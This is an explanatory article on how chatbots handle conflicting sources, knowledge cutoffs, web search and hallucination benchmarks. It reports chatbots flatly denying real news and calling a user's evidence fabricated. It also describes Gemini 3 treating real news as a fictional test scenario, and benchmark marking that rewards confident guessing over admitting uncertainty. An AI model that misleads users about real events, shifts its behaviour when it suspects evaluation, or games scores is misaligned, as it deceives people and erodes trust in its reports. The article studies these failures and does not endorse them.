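# How language models handle conflicting sources, fact-checking and current events

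## How a chatbot arrives at a factual answer

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and use them to produce new text. To answer a factual question, a chatbot can draw on what its model learned in training, text that someone gives it, and pages it finds by searching the web. These sources can disagree, any of them can be wrong, and what the model learned can become outdated after training ends.

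About half of American adults (49%) now use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, according to *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026). The Pew Research Center changed its question between the two surveys, so the size of the rise is less certain than its direction. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. About four in ten said they use chatbots to search for information, and 13% said they use them to get news. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so machine-written answers also reach some people who never open a chatbot.

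*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports a much larger survey, in which YouGov questioned almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of respondents called AI their main source of news. About a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to judge how reliable a news source is.

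### From question to answer

The question "Who is the prime minister of country X?" has a short answer that changes from time to time. Suppose Adler held the office for nine years, parliament replaced her with Benson in March, and someone asks a chatbot this question in June.

The model's part in the answer begins long before June. During training, a computer feeds the model a passage of text, has it predict the next word (strictly the next token, which may be only a piece of a word), and then slightly adjusts the model's weights so that the word that really came next becomes more probable. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine the model's predictions. After enough repetitions the model can compute, for any run of words,

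P(next word | all the words before it),

that is, a probability for every word that could come next. If many training texts put Adler's name beside the phrase "prime minister of X", then "Adler" becomes a probable continuation of "The prime minister of X is". The model contains no separate list of office-holders that an engineer could look up or correct. What a model can state from its trained weights alone is its memory, which researchers also call parametric knowledge.

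A model can answer wrongly because its training text contains errors, or because the text mentions a small country so rarely that no leader's name becomes much more probable than the others. It may also favour words that often occur together over the correct answer, as in experiments described by *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on models that meet contradictory information. A model that does this is more likely to name a leader with nine years of press coverage than one who has just taken office.

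Chance also affects the answer. Most chatbots draw the next word at random, in proportion to the computed probabilities or an adjusted version of them. If the model gives "Adler" a probability of 0.7 and "Benson" 0.3, and the system uses those numbers unchanged, it will name Benson about three times in ten, as fluently as it names Adler.

A model's training data also has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which it contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs of January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and August 2023 for Claude Opus 3. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), by the programmer Willison, gives June 2026 for the newer Claude Fable 5.1. Training data that stops in January doesn't include Benson's appointment in March, so two chatbots from one company can give different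 names for the same office on the same day, each in line with its training data.

A model that lacks the information to answer a question may still produce an answer. If the answer is plausible but false, or unsupported by anything the model consulted, it is called a hallucination. The model can instead abstain by declining to answer or responding "I don't know". The usual ways of training and scoring models favor guessing over abstention because they reward a lucky guess and give no credit for "I don't know".

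In June the question reaches the model inside a longer text called the context. This is all the text the model is given when it answers, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and search results. Users see only part of it. The company places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off, but doesn't publish the versions for chats with search turned on. When Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 what else its context held, the model listed guidelines for web search and citation among the unpublished parts. He had no direct way to check this list, though it fits the company's explanation.

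Today's date is among the most useful things in the context. A deployed model's weights don't change over time, so without a date the model has no sign of how much time has passed. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes the date and a rule for questions about current officeholders: the model should give its most recent information from before the cutoff, note that this may be outdated, and point the user to web search. The prompt also includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models in June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. This happened after the cutoff, so Claude Opus 5 can confirm it only because of the notice. Such instructions make a careful answer more likely but don't guarantee one. The context can also contain errors, whether in a notice or in a document the user pastes in.

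A system with web search must still decide whether to use it. According to Google's developer documentation for Gemini, the model analyses the question and determines whether a search could improve the answer. An earlier version of the feature gave each question a score between 0 and 1 and compared it with a threshold that the developer could set. At a threshold of 0 it always searched, and at 1 it never did; the default was 0.3. Skipping a search saves time, and it saves developers money because Google charges them for each query that a Gemini 3 model sends. But the question about country X looks like ordinary general knowledge, so a model trained on nine years of text about Adler can name her without running the search that would have found Benson.

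If the model does search, it writes the query itself. In Google's worked example, the question "Who won the euro 2024?" becomes the query "UEFA Euro 2024 winner", and one question may lead to several queries. A query such as "Prime Minister Adler news" would bias the results towards the wrong person. The search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the system copies text from some of them into the context before the model answers. This process is called retrieval. A reference page that nobody has revised since January may rank above a news report from March, the copied extract may stop before the sentence with Benson's name, or someone may have written the top result to mislead. Retrieval is the first stage to suspect when an answer is wrong, since *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traced over 70% of six chatbots' errors on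 fresh news to it.

The model then writes its answer, still one word at a time, basing each word on all the words before it, which now include the retrieved pages. The pages shift the probabilities, but the weights that favoured Adler have not changed, so the model's memory still influences the answer.

The last step is adding citations. In Google's format, each citation records a web address and the positions of the first and last characters of the passage it belongs to, so readers can see which link goes with which sentence. In the example reply about the football championship, the first sentence (characters 0 to 56) links to the broadcaster Al Jazeera, and the second links to UEFA, the governing body of European football. The format does not prove that the linked page contains the claim.

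### Three kinds of conflict

Xu and colleagues sort the disagreements that can arise in this process into three kinds, based on where the conflicting claims are found.

A memory conflict is a disagreement between a document in the context and the model's memory. For example, according to Willison, Anthropic had to state in the system prompt of Claude 4.6 that Donald Trump was the current president, inaugurated on 20 January 2025, because the model would otherwise deny it. He attributes this to the training cutoff combined with what the model had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. But Anthropic lists August 2025 as the end of the training data for its 4.6 models, seven months after the inauguration, so a model's memory can evidently fail to reflect an event that its training text covers.

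The survey gives two main causes of conflicts between a model's memory and a document, and they require opposite responses. If the world has changed since training, the document is right and the model should follow it. If somebody has planted a falsehood in the document, the model's memory may be right and the model should rely on it. A rule that always favours one source will therefore fail in predictable cases, and Xu and colleagues criticise many proposed remedies for assuming one cause and ignoring the other. Some researchers they cite propose that the model report both answers and let the user choose. That seems sensible for a disputed point, but it is unhelpful to someone who wants to know who is prime minister.

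A source conflict is a disagreement between two or more documents in the context. For example, a search about country X might return an April news report that names Benson and an old travel guide that names Adler. Here, too, one of the documents may be outdated or false. Dates usually resolve the conflict if one document is outdated and the pages include them, but they are less help against a fabricated report, which can carry today's date.

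A model's memory can also contain contradictions. A model trained on text up to May has seen both names. Without using any document, it might answer Benson when asked "Who is the prime minister of X?" and Adler when asked "Which politician heads the government of X?" According to the survey, the root cause is contradictory training texts, and randomness in the model's choice of words adds to the effect. In a 2023 study included in the survey, Zhao and colleagues reworded commonsense questions and measured an inconsistency rate of 13% for GPT-4, then among the strongest models. That figure is now out of date, but the mechanism behind it remains. The language of the question can also matter, because a model may hold different facts in different languages.

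Fixing one kind of conflict can cause another. Engineers can edit a single fact in the weights, but the change may not carry over to every wording of the question, leaving the model's memory inconsistent. They can also continue training on newer text, but this is expensive and risks losing older knowledge. Retrieval avoids both problems by leaving the weights unchanged, but the outdated fact then stays in memory and can conflict with the page that corrects it. It is harder to determine how models behave in such conflicts than to classify them. Most of the experiments in the survey used contradictions that researchers had manufactured, and Xu and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to documents from a real web search.

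### True, faithful and supported

An answer can be right in three senses. It is true if it matches the world at the time of the question. It is faithful if it matches the documents in the system's context. It is supported by its citation if the linked page contains grounds for the claim beside the link. The June question shows how easily an answer can be right in one sense and wrong in another.

| What happens | True? | Faithful to the documents? | Supported by its citation? |
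|---|---|---|---|
| The search finds only the old travel guide. The chatbot answers "Adler" and links to the guide. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The search finds the guide and the April news report. The chatbot answers "Benson" but links to the guide. | Yes | Yes, to the news report | No |
| The user uploads the guide and asks for a summary. A chatbot with newer training data writes that Benson is prime minister and cites the guide. | Yes | No | No |

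The first row is the most worrying for questions about current events, because the system showed all the usual signs of care. It searched, reported its source accurately, and linked to the right page. The habit in the third row would be a serious fault in a summary of a contract or a witness statement, where the task is to report what the document contains, although here it looks harmless and may please the user.

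Researchers have to choose which of the three to measure, and a good score on one is little evidence of a good score on the others. Suzgun and colleagues analysed citations separately from accuracy because a chatbot can give the right answer while citing an irrelevant or incorrect source. They also cite a study of medical answers by Wu and colleagues (2025), in which 30–50% of individual statements may have lacked adequate support from their sources. An unsupported statement can still be true, so that range is not the rate of medical errors.

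The three tests also differ in who can do them. Checking faithfulness requires the whole context, which a chatbot user seldom has, and checking truth requires evidence from outside the conversation. Citation support is the easiest for an ordinary reader to check, because it only requires opening the link and reading the source. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about this, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, against 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The gap is mostly due to how few people get news from chatbots, only 9% in these markets. About four in nine of those people click through often, if their reports are accurate. Those who do click through are more likely than users of search or social media to say they want to verify the news.

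## Chatbots that denied events after their knowledge cutoff

Several chatbots have told users that they had the current year wrong, or that an event leading that day's news had not happened. This goes further than giving an outdated answer, such as naming last year's prime minister as the current one.

On 17 November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its public release. When he told the model that it was 2025, it rejected the date, and according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) it also called his evidence fabricated. Karpathy had forgotten to switch on the model's Google Search tool. Turning it on changed the model's context but not its weights. The model then accepted the date and said it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe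 it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

A model can also do ordinary work while holding the same disbelief. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a session in which Gemini 3 Pro edited a nonfiction newsletter about recent AI news. In the summary of its reasoning, the model described the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". It still edited the text, and someone who read only the result might not have noticed the disbelief.

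On 3 January 2026 United States forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, examines the wrong answers. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, whose maker promises real-time content from the web, said the question's premise lacked credible support and that such claims probably came from misinformation. It added that Maduro was president "as of late 2025", which was true but didn't show whether he had been captured in January. On 5 January the Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT, which this time searched the web and answered correctly.

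Wired called the wrong answers expected behaviour, since the training data of the ChatGPT version it used ended in September 2024. The Tow Center objected that a fixed cutoff would give the same outdated answer every time. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the system probably searched the web on one occasion and not the other. This is the best explanation available, but it rests on two single questions rather than a controlled comparison. There was far more coverage to find on 5 January, and OpenAI may have adjusted the system after the bad publicity. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to the Tow Center, this meant that the system spent less computation on the answer, even though the question badly needed a search. The question's startling content may have set off the flag.

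Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026) compares how four chatbots answered the same questions from a journalist. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture and cited sources. ChatGPT drew on news articles for its first answer but presented the reports as speculative. When later asked whether the capture was legal, it replied that Donald Trump was not the sitting president and that the event was fictitious. It conceded only after the journalist corrected it. ChatGPT could search and apparently did so for some answers but not others.

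*Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a personal blog post, includes an exchange from 22 April 2026 in which ChatGPT still denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York, more than a hundred days after he took office. It is unclear whether web search was on, so the exchange is weak evidence about what caused the denial.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

The journalist at Republic World believed the model was GPT-5.2 and gave its cutoff as 31 August 2025. If both details are right, its training data covered the first seven months of Trump's second term, so the cutoff can't explain its answer about him. Anthropic's 4.6 models had the same problem with this fact.

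Part of the reason is that people keep writing about an event for years. A web crawl from August 2025 contains only a few months of text about an inauguration in January 2025, but ten years of text about an event in 2015. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) counted years in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model whose data ends in December 2023. The most common year in phrases of the form "In [year]" was 2008 in the data for the first stage of training and 2010 in the data for the second.

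The usual method for measuring the gap is now history, and so are the models on which researchers first tried it. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, separated the cutoff that a developer reports from the effective cutoff, which they defined for one resource at a time: the date of the version of that resource that best matches the model. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. For each version they computed the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text of N tokens:

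perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × the sum of log P(token | all the tokens before it) ).

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Training on a text lowers the model's perplexity on that text, so the month with the lowest average perplexity is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

As expected, three families of models trained on a collection called the Pile had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia from March 2020. The Pile includes a copy of Wikipedia from that month, counted three times. RedPajama best matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019, even though its developers had included a copy from March 2023. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data was from before 2023.

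Cheng and colleagues found two causes. New web crawls contain old pages, so a crawl from 2023 can hold copies of an article as it stood in 2016. Developers' software for removing duplicates also misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbering. Removing duplicates more thoroughly doesn't always help, because it can remove useful ones. For example, removing duplicates from the Pile deleted the extra copies of the 2020 Wikipedia and moved the effective cutoff earlier.

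Someone who asks about tax law may therefore get the rules of 2022 from a model with a stated cutoff in 2023. The method shows which version of a text a model predicts best, which may not be the version it uses in an answer. The gap also appears in later models. When van Adrichem and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ends in December 2023, the best match was May 2019. They count this as an error because they wanted to recover the end date of the data, but the earlier date may be more useful to someone asking about the contents of Wikipedia.

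### What year a model takes it to be

Van Adrichem and colleagues estimated that end date from verb tense. They gave models the words "In 1960 there", "In 1961 there" and so on, and compared the probabilities of past-tense verbs ("was", "were") with those of present and future ones ("is", "are", "will"). They took the first year in which the past tense was less probable as the model's implied present. Across 13 models that had not yet been trained as assistants, this year differed from the end of the training data by an average of ten months.

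Before assistant training, when asked directly for the year, the smaller OLMo 2 model gave answers that averaged 2011 and varied widely with the wording of the question. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the step that turns a text predictor into an assistant, it answered 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to every year in those conversations, it answered 2223. The year an assistant treats as current thus comes largely from the years in its example conversations, unless something in the context overrides it. The fine-tuning experiment used one small open model, so this is only a plausible explanation for Gemini 3.

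### Facts that change at different speeds

An old cutoff affects some answers much more than others. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, built FreshQA, a test of 600 questions of four types. Answers to never-changing questions, such as which breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping, almost never change. Slow-changing answers, such as how many vehicle models Tesla sells, typically change over several years, and fast-changing ones, such as Brad Pitt's most recent film, typically change within a year. False-premise questions contain an untrue statement that the model must point out.

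The researchers tested models on 26 April 2023, with and without Google Search results in the context. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under strict marking, which counted an answer as wrong if it contained any false or outdated statement.

| Model | Never-changing | Slow-changing | Fast-changing | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 58.7 | 15.2 | 4.0 | 25.8 |
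| GPT-3.5 with search results | 80.2 | 60.8 | 46.4 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 alone | 64.3 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4 with search results | 94.4 | 77.6 | 59.2 | 71.0 |

These scores are out of date, but the categories remain useful. Slow-changing facts are difficult for a system that must decide whether to search, because the wording of a question may not show that it needs current information. The phrase "most recent" shows this in a question about someone's films, but a question about a range of cars, like the one about country X's prime minister, has no such cue.

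FreshQA has also become less useful as a test. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) point out in *LiveNewsBench* that FreshQA's questions stay fixed while the answers change, often slowly and predictably, and that strong models can now answer a large share of them without searching. They built their own test from news that broke after the models' training, and the current edition uses events from November and December 2025. A language model drafts each question from several articles about one event, and a person checked the 200 questions used for the main results. Accuracy ranged from about 10% to about 90%, depending on the model, the software around it and the number of searches allowed.

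That range is wide partly because the questions are deliberately hard, so it doesn't show how often models make mistakes in everyday use. The standard set-up also gives every model a search tool, with up to five searches and five page visits. The set-up therefore measures how well a model searches when the task is built around searching, but the failure in January seems to have come earlier, in the decision whether to search at all.

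### Four remedies

The easiest remedy is to put today's date in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with every year from 1900 to 2250. A small model trained with such prompts gave the stated year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7% of cases. Among the newer Gemma and Qwen models they tested, the best matched its tenses to the year in 53.3% of cases. Most of those years are decades from the present, so this is a much harder test than moving a model forward by eighteen months. Still, a chatbot could give today's date correctly and then describe last spring's events in the future tense.

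A model also can't learn about recent events from the date alone. GPT-4 had access to the current date in the FreshQA test but, without search, answered only 12% of fast-changing questions correctly. It declined to answer 60% of them, which is better than inventing an answer but doesn't give the user the information. The date does let a model work out how much news it may have missed, such as sixteen months' worth if the context says January 2026 and the training data ends in September 2024.

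Searching by default would supply that news. Vu and colleagues sent every question to Google, word for word, which removed the decision whether to search, the step that seems to have failed in the Maduro case. This raised GPT-4's overall score from 28.6% to 75.6%. But because of the cost, companies leave that decision to automatic routing, and according to CJR they don't disclose how the routing works. Search also helps only if the model relies on the page it finds rather than its own memory. ChatGPT's first answer to Republic World drew on news reports of the capture but still treated them as speculation.

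Further training changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning on conversations with altered years reliably changed the year the model stated, but its verb tenses implied the target year in only one of eight attempts. Continued training on a large body of newer text worked better, though it leaves the model with another cutoff. Between the two main stages of OLMo 2's training, the year implied by its verb tenses rose from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one.

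Engineers can instead edit a fact directly by calculating a small change to the weights in a few layers that makes the model give a new answer to a chosen prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried two such techniques on the current year. The first, ROME, made the model state the right year for all eight targets but left its verb tenses in line with the early 2020s. The second, MEMIT, which they applied to the link between years and tenses, brought the tenses to within six years of every target, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. No method they tried shifted both the stated year and the tenses. The current year is unusual because it affects so much of grammar, so an edit to the name of a prime minister may work better, though it can still fail for some wordings of the question.

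### When doubt is reasonable

A chatbot that accepted every startling message would be worse than one that sometimes denies the news. Many of the pictures of Maduro's capture were fake, even though the capture was real. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) describes how fact-checkers used a watermark detector to show that some of the viral photographs came from Google's AI tools. Tuquero's *After Nicolás Maduro’s capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral* (2026) reports that one X user admitted making a picture of soldiers in fatigues escorting Maduro. A chatbot shown that picture on 3 January should have doubted it and looked up the event.

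A model's memory can justify doubt about some events and not others, and the difference can be put in terms of odds:

odds of the event, given no memory of it = odds beforehand × P(no memory, if it happened) / P(no memory, if it did not).

If a user claims that foreign troops captured a president in 2015, the model has good reason to reject the claim, because such an event would have left a vast amount of text in the training data and the model would almost certainly remember it. If the supposed date is after the cutoff, the model would have no memory of the event whether or not it happened, so the lack of memory is no evidence. Events from the last months before the cutoff fall in between, because the training data covers them thinly. Captures of presidents are rare, so a single unsupported message still deserves caution, but a model that replies "That didn't happen" is treating a claim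 about an event after the cutoff like the claim about 2015.

To a language model, a question about very recent news looks just like a question with a false premise. Vu and colleagues give the example "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" The premise was false in 2023 but would become true if he married. The researchers also tested telling models to check whether each question had a valid premise before answering it. With search results in the context, this instruction raised GPT-3.5's score on false-premise questions from 36.3% to 59.7% but lowered its score on questions with true premises from 62.5% to 27.1%. GPT-4, the stronger model, gained about six points on false-premise questions and lost about three on the others.

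Security training may also contribute. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a commenter wonders whether Gemini's disbelief is a side effect of making it resistant to prompt injection, an attack in which planted text makes false claims about a model's situation so that it will follow the attacker's instructions. This is speculation, but resisting such attacks does conflict with accepting true updates, because a message giving a later date than the model expects could be an attack or could be correct.

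A search settles most such cases in seconds. Wired advised users to remember that chatbots may not know about recent events. The Tow Center rejected this advice because users cannot see or control the signals that determine whether a chatbot searches. In its view, a company that advertises live search has sold a defective product if its chatbot does not search when asked a plain question about the news.

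## Why models guess instead of declining

A chatbot that lacks a fact and doesn't search can still tell the user that it doesn't know. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions built at OpenAI that can be used to measure how often models do so. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question has a single answer that should never change, and two people had to find the same answer independently. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. SimpleQA is therefore much harder than everyday questions, and its error rates don't carry over to them. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

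The models normally answer without web access, so the test measures memory. Another language model then gives each answer one of three grades. "Correct" means the answer contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. "Incorrect" means it contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge such as "I am not totally sure". "Not attempted" covers "I don't know" and any incomplete answer that doesn't contradict the reference answer.

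OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small models on this test, using figures from the GPT-5 system card, the safety report for that model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, reran the comparison for their Nature article *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The table gives percentages of all questions.

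| Model and test run | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini, system card | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| o4-mini, system card | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini, Nature | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, Nature | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |

Someone who looked only at the first column would choose o4-mini, which gave about three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. Yet o4-mini doesn't seem to have known more. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had left about 62 in every 100 questions blank, mostly ones it would have got wrong. Guessing on them added roughly 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones.

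### Facts without a pattern

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a two-step explanation of why a model would produce a false date. The first step concerns the base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. They prove that this model will produce some errors even if its training text contains none.

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but birthdays don't. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthdays appear there only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates that if 20% of the items in a sample occur once, the next item has about a 20% chance of being new. A base model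 learns to write statements in the proportions in which they occur, so about a fifth of the birthdays it writes will belong to people whose dates it never saw. It has to invent those dates, and each has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The model may well remember the birthdays it saw once, but their share indicates how many others are missing.

The proof works by comparing writing with a yes/no task, in which a classifier must decide whether a statement is valid. Any language model can act as this classifier: it accepts a statement if its probability for that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. On a test that is half valid statements and half random errors, Kalai and colleagues show that

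error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training data give to the statements the classifier accepts, and is small if the two match. For a birthday absent from the training text, the classifier can do no better than chance. Its error rate is 1/2, so the model's error rate when writing is close to 1.

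For facts with no pattern, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, minus corrections that shrink as the data grows. If that share is 20%, each person has 364 possible wrong dates and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 7.7% with a million training statements and 18.9% with a billion.

The floor applies only to a model that reproduces the proportions of its training text. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and later training can move a model toward that behavior. The theory also doesn't cover every kind of false answer. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earliest version, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is anything the source of the training documents contains, whether or not it is true. By that definition, a model that still names Adler as prime minister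 in June has made no error. The theory also doesn't cover the publication titles that models invent, since most real titles appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store for such details than a database.

### Tests that reward a guess

The second step comes after base training, when developers try to remove such errors and choose between model versions partly by their test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so a model always does better on average by answering. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests, including the programming test SWE-bench and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine used this marking. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit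 for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than for a fair answer with factual errors.

This shows what the tests reward, but it doesn't prove that they caused the behaviour. The results in Wei and colleagues suggest that a developer's own choices matter a good deal. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o left 1.0% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35.0%, though both companies were competing on much the same public tests. Extra computation before answering doesn't reliably make models decline when they should. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* suggests that the company's early reasoning models declined more often because they could use the extra time to recognise what they didn't know, but o4-mini, a later reasoning model, hardly ever declined.

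Kalai and colleagues propose to change the marking. Each question would come with a confidence threshold t and a statement of the scores: 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, so it should decline. Under ordinary marking, the same guess earns 0.6. At t = 0.5 the penalty is only 1, and the guess is worth making, with an expected score of 0.2.

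Some school examinations have penalized wrong answers for decades. The new idea is to tell the model the penalty in the tests that developers already compete on. Without a stated confidence threshold, a cautious model scores better when the penalty is high, one that guesses more scores better when it is low, and no imperfect model is best in both cases. A separate hallucination test doesn't help much if every other test still rewards guessing.

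### Four models under the new rule

For the Nature article, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four large models in February 2026. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers each question twice, judges whether the answers agree, and declines if they don't. The table shows percentages without the safeguard and then with it. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores by subtraction, so rounding may put them off by a point or two.

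| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and one third of those from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who reports accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the safeguard raised every model's score, with GPT-5 rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

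Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, and they used each model's default settings, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the companies. It is better evidence of how often strong models in early 2026 still gave wrong answers from memory to questions chosen to be difficult.

### Can a model tell when it is unsure?

The proposed rule is useless if a model cannot estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Researchers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state a percentage with each answer, answers with higher percentages were more often right, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. When they asked each question 100 times and counted how often the most common answer came up, that frequency was a better guide to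 accuracy. For o1-preview, the best of the OpenAI models they tested, the two were roughly equal.

So the models have at least some of the information, but they use it badly in what they say. The Nature experiment supports this. Stating a penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's score under that penalty from 0.02 to 0.22, and with one exception the models declined more often as the stated threshold rose. But they still declined far too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than a program that always replied "I don't know".

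OpenAI replies that it can be easier for a model to recognize its limits than to answer correctly. A small model trained on no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model trained on some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. That seems right when a model lacks a fact, but less so when the fact it has is outdated. A model trained on nine years of text about Adler would name her twice in a row, pass the consistency check and answer with high confidence.

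### Would users accept more refusals?

GPT-5-mini declined more than half of the questions in both test runs, and a chatbot that did this in ordinary use would probably lose users to one that always answered. Ordinary questions are much easier than SimpleQA's, so it would decline fewer of them. The Nature experiment measured only scores, not how many fewer it would decline or how many refusals users would tolerate.

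Kalai and colleagues accept that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test that states one is less like real use. The right threshold also depends on the question. They contrast an invented meaning for an acronym, which does little harm, with an invented capacity limit for a lift, which could be dangerous. A company would have to choose thresholds for its users or train the model to infer them.

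Between guessing and declining, a model can also ask what the user means, leave out a doubtful detail, or say "sometime in autumn" instead of giving an exact date. SimpleQA would grade the vague date as not attempted if it were true. It would grade a wrong name as incorrect even if the model gave a clear warning, although the warning might have led a user to check.

### Newer tests

Several successors to SimpleQA now exist, and it matters who runs them and how they count. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions at Google, removing wrong reference answers, duplicates and an imbalance of topics. In their own test in September 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with an F-score of 55.6. For c correct, i incorrect and n unattempted answers, this score is

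F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

The F score gives some credit for declining, but not much. Under its formula, answering raises F whenever the chance of being right is more than about half of F. A model with a score of 55.6 therefore gains by guessing when it is only 28% sure.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models from many developers, penalizes wrong answers more heavily in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), whose main index subtracts them from right answers. Only three leading models scored above zero at its launch in November 2025. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. Of the questions it didn't get right, Grok 4 answered 64% wrongly instead of declining, and GPT-5 answered 81% wrongly. The benchmark calls this share the hallucination rate. Out of all questions, Grok 4 was wrong on about 39% and GPT-5 on about 49%.

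The website Live in the Future lists later rates from the same test: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, and all three companies have since released newer models, so they are weak evidence about current models. If they are right, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, far more than GPT-5 did. It declined only about 6% of the questions, so it still guessed at most of those it could not answer correctly.

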